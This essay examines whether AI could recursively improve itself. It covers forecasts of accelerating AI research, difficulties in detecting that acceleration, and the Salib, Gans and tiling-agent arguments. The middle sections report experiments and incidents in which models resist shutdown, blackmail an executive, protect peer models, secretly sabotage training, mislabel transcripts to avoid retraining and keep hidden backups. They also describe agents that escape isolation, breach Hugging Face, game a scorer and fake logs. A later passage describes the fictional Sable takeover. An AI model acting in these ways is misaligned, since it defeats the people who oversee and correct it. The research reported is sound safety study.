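Most of the people who study AI progress did not foresee the acceleration in AI research. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert put it at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

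People at the AI companies expected more than outsiders did. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Both have reasons to talk up their technology, but so far their view has held up better than the outsiders'.

Forecasts made since the report are bolder. A naive extrapolation in the same post puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The post also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both assume that the remaining work is like the work already automated. Companies hand over the easiest tasks first, so a share that rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months could easily stall at 70, though it might also keep rising.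 METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

### Whether anyone would notice

If the loop strengthened slowly, a company tracking its own pace would find the approach to the threshold hard to miss. By the formula above, the pace would be twice the old rate when the loop reached 50% of the necessary strength, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%.

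However, the formula gives the pace only after everything has had time to adjust. It takes months for new methods to pass through training into a better model, and longer for that model to change how people do research. If the loop's strength rose from 0.5 to 1.1 within a few months, the pace at the moment of crossing might still be about double. Nothing visible happens at the threshold, where growth stops depending on new inputs. Companies never stop adding inputs, so nobody can observe how progress would go without them.

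There would also be false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until it can improve that part no further. If AI can improve only a process that uses half the computing power, training as a whole can never become more than twice as efficient, but for a few months the gains would look just like the start of an explosion. Telling the two apart would require knowing which parts of training were improving.

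The tests are becoming less informative. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete evaluations of research tasks had begun to "saturate", meaning that models score too well on them for further gains to show. ECI scores mostly reflect tasks with answers that are easy to check, and a system might improve quickly on those while its judgement about what to research hardly improved. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind, in software and mathematics but not in the wider economy, is more likely in the near term. People watching employment or economic growth for the first sign of trouble would then see very little.

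Outsiders see even less. The thezvi post concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that nothing had changed apart from one step up when Mythos appeared. More frequent releases can also make a company seem to be progressing faster when the underlying trend hasn't changed, so Epoch AI tries smoothing the record between releases in its test for acceleration.

All of this concerns a gradual approach. In the original scenario, someone would have to recognise that a system is one discovery away, which is more difficult. Cunningham and colleagues' model at least gives "one discovery away" a meaning. If the loop has a strength of 0.56, any discovery that made it 1.8 times stronger would be enough, whereas on Naam's figures the discovery would have to make it 5 to 10 times stronger. The measurements can therefore show how big the missing discovery would have to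 be, but not whether it exists or whether anyone is about to make it.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a crossing could begin with a narrow system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores. It could find a method that lets models learn from very few examples and update their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) while in use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. This is close to the first premise of the feared scenario, and the economists who suggest it think the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself. No index would have moved beforehand. The researchers who ran the experiment would probably notice something unusual within days or weeks, if they were still reading the results themselves, but the public might not find out for months.

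### Data that would settle it

Three sets of numbers from the companies would narrow the range a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing. They also ask how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running AI models for research. No public figures exist for the last of these. Finally, they ask for direct measures of what models contribute, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced.

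The most valuable missing number is the gain in output from one more point of capability. A company could measure it by giving different models to different teams at random, but the models would need to be several points apart. Suppose that output varies by about 50 per cent between similar teams. With models one point apart, it would take nearly 900 teams in each group to tell a 15 per cent effect from a 9 per cent one reliably, and no AI company has that many. With models five points apart, about 35 teams in each group would be enough. Half the company would still have to work for some weeks with a model it knew to be worse, which is a lot to ask of a company racing its competitors.

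As a cheaper method, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would be guesses, but they would be some evidence of whether limited computing power would hold back a company with a million automated researchers. Managers also have less reason to flatter themselves when answering these questions than when estimating their own productivity.

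METR has already seen much of the relevant data. Its full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted parts of it, including the analysis of the bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

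His argument is a good one for withholding the methods but a weaker one for withholding the totals. A rival would gain little from knowing whether one more ECI point raises Anthropic's research productivity by 6 per cent or 20, but a government would learn whether it had years or months to prepare. For now, the nearest thing to a warning system is a review by an outside group that one company invited in for eleven weeks. No outside group has published a comparable review of OpenAI or Google.

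## What present systems do when faced with shutdown or confinement

Anyone who can run a model can threaten to switch it off and record what it does, whereas outsiders can't easily measure how fast AI companies are improving their models. Researchers have run such experiments since 2024, and the results bear on premise 3, that the system acts to preserve itself. In July 2026 a real breach tested premise 5, that confinement would fail.

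### Maths problems and a shutdown script

The simplest experiment comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. As Thorstad describes it, Palisade gave thirteen models maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

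Nobody had told the models to accept shutdown. When the user's message told them to, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the instructions made it clear that it should comply even if this left its task unfinished, and to 2 per cent when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

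Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a review of these experiments, reports that in an earlier round o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 with one, while Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. But Chin puts Grok 4's resistance under the strongest wording at about 90 per cent, which contradicts Thorstad's 2 per cent. Palisade placed its instructions in the user's message in some trials and in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) in others, so the two accounts may describe different trials, in which case Grok 4's behaviour depended heavily on where the instruction appeared.

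Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were simply ambiguous. The user wants all the problems solved and also wants the model to accept a shutdown that makes this impossible, and hasn't said which matters more. The team built its own version of the test and applied a stricter standard, under which anything other than shutting down at once counted as a failure. It then ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

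| Condition | Runs in which the model shut down at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted shutdown most when it learned that its operators would wipe it, and should have resisted just as much after finishing its work as before. Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

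Gemini's written reasoning suggests another cause. In 89 per cent of the runs where it was told to allow shutdown but did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It may have interpreted getting past the script as what the user wanted.

These results are good evidence that the models don't value survival as an end in itself. They are much weaker evidence against the argument that an AI will resist shutdown to achieve its goals, because a model that stays on to finish its maths problems is doing roughly what that argument predicts. An operator who foresees a conflict between the task and a shutdown can settle it with one clear sentence, but an agent working on a project for months will meet conflicts that no one foresaw.

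The experiments also don't rule out a weak preference for staying on. Chin reports that Palisade's models resisted more when they learned they would never run again. DeepMind's team saw no such effect, but it had already told its models that shutdown took priority. Both findings could be right if a clear instruction overrides the preference.

Thorstad gives three further reasons for caution. Nothing harmful would have followed if the models had stayed on, the evidence comes from one study of one task, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a poor safety record. The third reason applies only to runs in which the user had asked for compliance. In the other runs, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The evidence is also no longer limited to one task, because Palisade has since tried another, with a robot in place of the simulated computer. According to Chin,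 instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance without eliminating it. A one-week replication of the Palisade and DeepMind tests, published by BlueDot Impact, did not establish whether more pressure or a different shutdown mechanism would bring the resistance back.

### Threats of replacement

Other experiments give a model both a reason to resist and a harmful way to do it. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages about a plan to replace it soon with another model. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement in about 2 per cent of runs, and tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5 per cent. When Apollo asked o1 about these actions, it nearly always denied them or gave a false explanation. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable the monitor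 fell below 1 per cent. Apollo was testing whether o1 could scheme at all, so these figures are a poor guide to how often it would scheme in ordinary use.

Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" found much higher rates. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies ordinary business tasks and access to a fictional firm's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In a harsher version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Explicitly ordering the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail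 less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

In one control condition, which bears directly on the meaning of premise 3, the researchers gave the models no particular goal and told them that the replacement would have exactly the same priorities. An agent that protects itself only for the sake of its task should accept such a replacement, but most of the models still resorted to blackmail. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes questioned whether the replacement really had the same priorities and sometimes just asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

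A later Anthropic study suggests that much of this behaviour was habit. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude 4 treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools on its own, so in an unfamiliar situation it relied on what it had learned from human writing. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on invented stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. This drop is easier to explain if the model was following a learned pattern than if it had worked out that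 blackmail served its goal.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

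Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on these tests, the best possible result, and The Jerusalem Post reports perfect scores for Anthropic's models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the test, so their zeros mainly show that the training worked. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's zero doesn't guarantee that it is safe in other situations.

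*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a simpler explanation that DeepMind researchers offered in March 2026. They traced most of the blackmail and sabotage in earlier studies to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without that language, such behaviour almost disappeared, and companies hardly ever use such language in practice. This explanation fits Apollo's results well, but it doesn't explain why most models in Anthropic's study resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal.

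### Models that protect other models

Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, led a study that also used no such language. *AI models will secretly scheme* describes the setup. One model had to grade the work of another, which the researchers call its peer, or manage the server that held the peer's files. If the model did the job honestly, its peer would be shut down. No one asked the model to prevent this, but it could read documents about its past dealings with the peer.

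All seven models that the team first tested protected their peers at least some of the time, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or moving the peer's files to safety. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of the trials in which it had got on well with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro moved the peer's files in up to 97 per cent of trials. Some models graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

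A peer's presence also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when it was alone and in 31 per cent when a peer was present. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Flash were shut down.

Neither of the earlier explanations easily accounts for this, because the instructions were clear enough and keeping another model running didn't help with the task. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. The possibilities it lists include role-play, patterns in the training data, safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Role-play seems at least as likely as a genuine motive, because friendly dealings followed by a threat to the friend are a very familiar plot. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently moved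 a peer's files when the team ran the test in software that companies use to build agents.

The conference version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that it too protected both itself and its peers. Its methods may have been as mild as Haiku's open refusals. But Opus 4.5 had a perfect score of zero on Anthropic's blackmail tests, so the result shows that a perfect score on one test can predict little about behavior on another.

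*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a fictional AI laboratory. An agent had to run a training experiment after its managers overruled its objection that the experiment would leave a model unable to withdraw its consent to further training. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. The other eleven models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. Because each model had only 20 runs, one that never secretly sabotaged the experiment might still do so up to 16 per cent of the time, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

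In another of their tests, models had to report whether the AI in a set of transcripts had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused a request on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant", but the inspecting model knew that developers would use this label to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10 and GPT-5.4 in none. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would lead to the retraining, all 30 labels were correct. The Claude models could therefore label the transcripts correctly, and their earlier errors were due to the consequence of the correct label.

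This behavior looks more like goal preservation than self-preservation, because the models were protecting a value rather than their own operation. It also weakens containment, because companies increasingly rely on AI to oversee AI. Lynch and colleagues point out that a research agent could sabotage a training run while the model reviewing its work did not report it because it shared the objection.

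In their clearest case of self-protection, a simulated Gemini agent was instructed to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began winding down its work, the agent first saved its memory files in a public place and asked readers to copy them. When told to take the copy down, it removed the visible request but kept a secret backup. The instruction to comply was fairly clear, so ambiguity is a weaker excuse here than in the maths test. But this was one transcript, which the researchers found by searching for failures, and they did not estimate how often this happens.

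### Tests that a model may recognise

Most of these scenarios are implausible, and a model may notice. Suppose that a model recognises a test in a share $a$ of runs and misbehaves at a rate $t$ in those, and that it misbehaves at a rate $d$ when it takes the situation to be real. Researchers measure a mixture of the two:

$$m = a\,t + (1-a)\,d$$

The rate that matters in actual use is $d$, how often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. If the model recognises the test in 80 per cent of runs and the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2 per cent, $d$ could be 10 per cent, provided the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. It could also be zero, if all the misbehaviour comes from runs in which the model recognised the test and acted out the scenario.

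There is evidence for both kinds of error. Chin reports that Claude attempted blackmail much more often in Anthropic's 2025 study when its reasoning treated the situation as real. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents being tested. The suppression might have had other effects too, so 7 per cent may not be the model's true rate, but the zero clearly depended in part on the model recognising the test. In DeepMind's maths test, by contrast, Gemini's suspicion that it faced a puzzle probably made it resist more.

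Checking whether a model says it suspects a test doesn't establish whether that suspicion affects its behaviour. In the fictional laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to support a conclusion. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

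The problem gets worse as the tests become better known. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining was complete before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models can't have read about it, but newer models may have. Researchers also adjust their scenarios until some model misbehaves, which makes that model look worse than models they never tried to provoke. These experiments show what models can do under pressure, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a model would resist shutdown in an ordinary office.

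### The Hugging Face breach

In another test, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set about 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity exercises. According to Chan and colleagues, each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Instead, the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

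Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an outside account of what happened. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and together they spent six days at OpenAI. They say OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. Six days is very little time for an incident on this scale. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, nearly 60 each, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

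The agents were trying to get a better score on exercises from a test called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary that they found a way to cheat on all the exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheats. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. Attacking another company went far beyond what the exercises required, but the aim was still a better score.

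Noze reports that the agents faked 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, which makes any finding about their motives less certain. The messages are probably better evidence than the transcripts, because the agents wrote them to each other on a board that was not meant to exist. The agents did not all behave alike, even though they faced the same kind of task. At least one called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

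Nobody discovered the breach for several days, according to Schlak (2026) in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*. Agents that needed four hours to defeat a test could do a great deal in several days.

The breach therefore supports premise 5 but not premise 3. The agents got out of confinement, coordinated and hid their tracks, but none of this required a wish to survive, and they probably would have done the same if they had been indifferent to shutdown. But nobody was threatening to shut them down, so the incident can't show that they would have accepted it. Premise 5 concerns a system that has improved itself far beyond its operators. These agents had not done that, which makes their escape more worrying, but they escaped from one test environment, and better barriers might have held them.

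Schlak also describes a Reuters report, based on several sources, that OpenAI staff had found notes in which an AI explained how future versions of it could get around the company's security measures. It is unclear whether either of the models behind the breach wrote them. If the report is accurate, the notes are the closest thing in the record to a system helping its successors escape control. However, agents often leave notes so that later sessions can continue a task, and these may simply have explained how to get past an obstacle.

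Lynch and colleagues mention a smaller incident that happened outside any test. A volunteer who maintained open-source software rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to get its work accepted. Here too, the agent's survival was not at stake.

Palisade suspects that its shutdown results come partly from training on maths and programming problems, which may reward models for getting past obstacles. That habit could also explain the breach, since a sealed test environment is an obstacle just as a shutdown script is. If Palisade is right, more training of this kind could make containment harder even if no model ever values its own existence.

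Kutasov and colleagues looked for a similar cause of Claude's blackmail and rejected it, partly because further training by reward made their models behave better. But that training used tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training on maths and code. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic has largely eliminated blackmail by its models in its own tests, but the July agents were cheating on a test, not blackmailing anyone to avoid shutdown. The methods that reduced blackmail may do little to prevent cheating.

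## Would a self-protecting system choose to improve itself?

A system can resist shutdown or break out of a test without improving itself. Premise 4 adds that it would improve itself once it could. The usual reason given is instrumental convergence, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor, argued in May 2024 that an AI would have good reason to hesitate, because the improved AI might have different goals and enough power to get its way. People worry about building such an AI for the same reason. Salib writes of AIs "fearing" their successors, but he means only that they would act as if they did.

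### An AI's own alignment problem

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips. It builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the computers its maker runs on. Giving the successor the same goal doesn't solve the problem if the goal is for each AI to maximise the paper clips it makes itself, because the two AIs then compete for steel and the successor is stronger.

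The first AI could instead retrain itself, or train a successor on the same scoring program. That isn't safe either, because a trained system can end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded, like the agent that collected useless keys. Suppose that training rewarded the first AI for paper clips and it came to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same rewards might discover that casting is more efficient, and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips but use up the metal the first AI wanted to bend. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own aims among billions of parameters and transfer them exactly, which nobody knows how to do.

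If the retrained system values casting, nothing is left to protect the old goal, whether or not the system counts as the same individual.

This is a good argument against assuming that any capable AI would improve itself as soon as it could. Anyone who thinks alignment is hard for people needs a reason to think it would be easy for an AI of similar ability.

### The order in which three abilities arrive

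In Salib's account, whether a system refrains from improving itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that a misaligned successor would be dangerous, and aligning a successor with its own goals. It could acquire these abilities in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | What the system does | Salib's danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
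| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The rating for "recognise, align, improve" looks too low. By the time this system can improve itself, it can already align a successor, so it has no reason to wait. Salib later groups this order with the last two in the table, as cases that at first seem quite dangerous. The outcome depends only on what else the system can do when it becomes able to improve itself. If it can align a successor, it goes ahead safely by its own standards. If it recognises the danger but can't align a successor, it waits. If it can do neither, it goes ahead unaware of the danger.

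Salib thinks "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely order because it runs from the easiest task to the hardest. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. When he wrote, GPT-4 could already explain the danger but was not very good at AI research. He finds some comfort in the orders where alignment comes before self-improvement. Those orders are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI, in which case people, who can already improve AI, should solve alignment soon too.

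He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People could use the pause to solve alignment first.

The plateau hasn't appeared so far. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, but people still direct most of that research, so the prediction hasn't been fairly tested. The pause might also be short. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines 10,000 copies of the most trustworthy human researchers running at ten times normal speed, and predicts that they would do more alignment research within months than the whole field has done to date. At first they would only have to align an AI slightly more capable than themselves. The essay presents this as a reason for optimism, but a misaligned system with that many copies could make equally fast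 progress on keeping its successors loyal to itself.

A model might also be able to explain a danger when asked but fail to act on that knowledge in the middle of a task. In a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), the host suggested that Salib's paper would end up in the next model's training data, so the model would learn about the danger. It might, but a model trained on the paper could still train its replacement without connecting the warning to what it was doing.

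### Gans's jungle

The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The model describes a "jungle" economy in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. A paper-clip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. If the paper-clip AI switches on this specialist, the specialist becomes the stronger of the two and puts every resource into gaining more power, so no paper clips get made. Without the specialist there would be at least a few, so the paper-clip AI leaves it off.

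But the paper-clip AI in Gans's model does switch on research AIs, because they can't seize anything and it can withhold resources from them. So the model shows that an AI might refrain from a power grab while its research continued, not that it would refrain from improving itself. The feared scenario is about research, which Gans assumes is separate from power. In practice, an AI that excels at software research is probably also good at breaking into other people's computers.

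Gans discusses two ways his result could fail. First, the paper-clip AI might find a way to reward the specialist for handing over its gains and then stopping. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist would keep going as long as it thought it might be needed. Second, a single AI might be able to gain power while binding its later self to its original goals, which would bring back the full danger. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. Salib calls the model's assumptions highly debatable and builds his own argument without them.

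### Improvements that leave the goals alone

Some improvements don't change a system's goals. A model on faster processors gives the same answers sooner. Salib objects that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that running at enormous speed could give it new priorities. But a company would willingly supply the processors. Engineers also find ways to run the same model more cheaply, and they can check that nothing has changed by comparing its outputs before and after. In Ord's "labour explosion" the AIs become more numerous but no smarter, so a system that wanted to keep its goals would have little reason to object.

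Copying raises a different worry. Salib argues that a goal is likely to refer to the system that has it, so two copies would each try to take the metal for itself. He adds that large organisations often drift away from what their members want. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the Hugging Face breach, which is some evidence that copies would not compete. A cautious system could also delete each copy when it finished its task, before it had much time to drift.

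More copies and faster processors may not produce superintelligence, but they would speed up research into aligning a successor and so shorten the wait before building one.

Critics also point out that alignment may be easier for a system with a simple goal. If the goal fits into one line of code, the system can copy that line into its successor, which it couldn't do with something like human values. Systems with simple goals would then be the least cautious about improving themselves, even though they are the ones whose caution people most need. Salib's metal-bending example answers part of this, because a trained neural network doesn't store its goal as a line of code, however simple the goal sounds. That answer would fail if the missing discovery in premise 1 were a design whose goals anyone could read and copy.

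### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Readable goals might still not be enough. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which build similar agents that do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the original agent needs some way to trust that all these later agents will keep goals like its own.

Suppose an agent reasons from a set of axioms $T$ and acts only when it can prove from $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the point of a smarter successor is to think of actions that the agent hasn't. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true:

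$$T \vdash \big(\mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi\big) \quad \text{for every statement } \varphi.$$

Here $\varphi$ could be "this action is safe", and $\mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi)$ means that $\varphi$ has a proof from $T$. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves that $\mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi)$ implies $\varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. So the agent can have the guarantee only for actions it could prove safe without the successor. If it had the guarantee for every statement, $T$ would prove every statement, including the false ones.

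The agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor slightly weaker axioms, which it can justify using its own stronger ones. But the successor must weaken the axioms again for the next generation, and a simple chain of this kind ends after a fixed number of steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they left the problem largely open for agents that reason with probabilities.

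Language models, like people, act without waiting for proofs, so the theorem won't stop a system that acts on good evidence. But small risks accumulate. If each modification independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the system's goals, the goals have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 modifications and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000.

A backup offers limited protection against a change in goals, because the changed system would have no reason to restore the old version. It might also have rewritten the tests meant to detect the change.

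### When the gamble pays

An AI could still decide the risk is worth taking. In an invented example, a system has a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1 if it stays as it is, and a 20 per cent chance of an outcome worth 5 if it improves itself. Any other outcome is worth nothing. Staying as it is is worth 0.3 on average and improving is worth 1, so the system should improve itself even though it is less likely to succeed.

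Now let the better outcome be worth $v$ instead of 5, and let $c$ be the chance that people replace the system before it can finish if it stays as it is. A system that has been replaced gets nothing. Improving is better when

$$0.2\,v > 0.3\,(1-c).$$

If nobody is going to replace the system, the choice flips at $v = 1.5$. Below that, it depends on the threat of replacement:

| Value of success after improving | Chance of replacement above which improving is better |
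|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

The last row could describe a successor that shares only half of the system's aims, which is still a better bet than near-certain replacement. So a secure system with a modest goal declines to improve itself, as Salib expects, while an ambitious system, or one that expects to be replaced, improves itself despite the risk. AI companies replace their models often, so any present model that thought about it should put $c$ close to 1. Salib does discuss replacement, but as a reason for AIs to stop people from building better models, which would lower $c$.

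The example also treats a rogue successor as no worse than any other failure, but a system with a lot to lose should be more careful. If a rogue successor caused a loss of more than 0.875, perhaps by destroying work the system had already finished, the system would do better to stay as it is, even with a prize of 5.

### Preserving the system or preserving its goals

All of this assumes that the system cares about a goal. One that cared about its own survival would often choose the opposite:

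| Proposed change | A system that values its goal | A system that values its own survival |
|---|---|---|
| The same model on faster processors | Accepts | Accepts |
| Retraining that may alter its goals | Resists | May accept, if it regards the result as itself |
| A new model with the same goals, which replaces it | Accepts | Resists |

Before building a successor, a system that valued its own survival would need both to solve alignment and to have some assurance that the successor would keep it running. It would therefore have less reason than a goal-driven system to build a new model, but it might object less to being retrained.

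Experiments on present models have given mixed results. Most models in Anthropic's blackmail study behaved as though they valued survival, while the Claude models that mislabelled transcripts behaved as though they valued a goal.

### An AI that waits

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Salib about the incentive but still expect disaster. In their 2025 story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable steals its own weights and runs a secret copy of itself on 2,000 processors. It then tries to improve itself and finds that further training would change its goals. It isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand, so it waits.

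Meanwhile Sable earns and steals money, sabotages rival AI projects, and builds an AI that specialises in biomedicine. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the book, describes this AI as smarter than Sable in its narrow field but crippled so that it follows orders. Sable uses it to design a virus, and within six months of the outbreak a tenth of humanity is dead. Three years after its training, Sable finally understands its own workings. It rewrites itself twice, keeping its memories and preferences, and soon becomes a superintelligence.

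Sable recognises the danger before it can align a successor, so it largely follows the order that Salib considers most likely and safest. The story is fiction, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't present its details as predictions. But it shows a weakness in the low rating, because an AI that postpones improving itself can do a lot of harm while it waits. Salib would partly agree, since he thinks AIs well short of superintelligence could be as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war.

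KvmanThinking (2025) goes further and argues in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* that an AI clever enough to improve itself with its values intact could probably take over without improving itself. If so, most of the danger in the feared scenario could remain even if premise 4 were false.

### Refusing together, and obeying orders

An AI achieves little by choosing not to improve itself if another AI goes ahead. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate on this better than rival companies do. They might show each other their code, identical copies could predict one another's decisions, and at first there might be only a handful of AIs able to improve themselves. He suggests they might even hold back human researchers by corrupting data or planting bugs. That would slow the arrival of superintelligence, but an AI that secretly sabotages its developers' work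 is already out of their control.

A participant in KvmanThinking's discussion objects that if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor, the hundredth will build it. Even if each AI were 99 per cent likely to refuse, independently of the rest, the chance of all 100 refusing would be only 37 per cent. KvmanThinking answers that any AI with goals would care whether its successor shared them. But the participant points out that present agents, when told to speed up a piece of code, do so and are very unlikely to ask whether the code will help to train a competitor.

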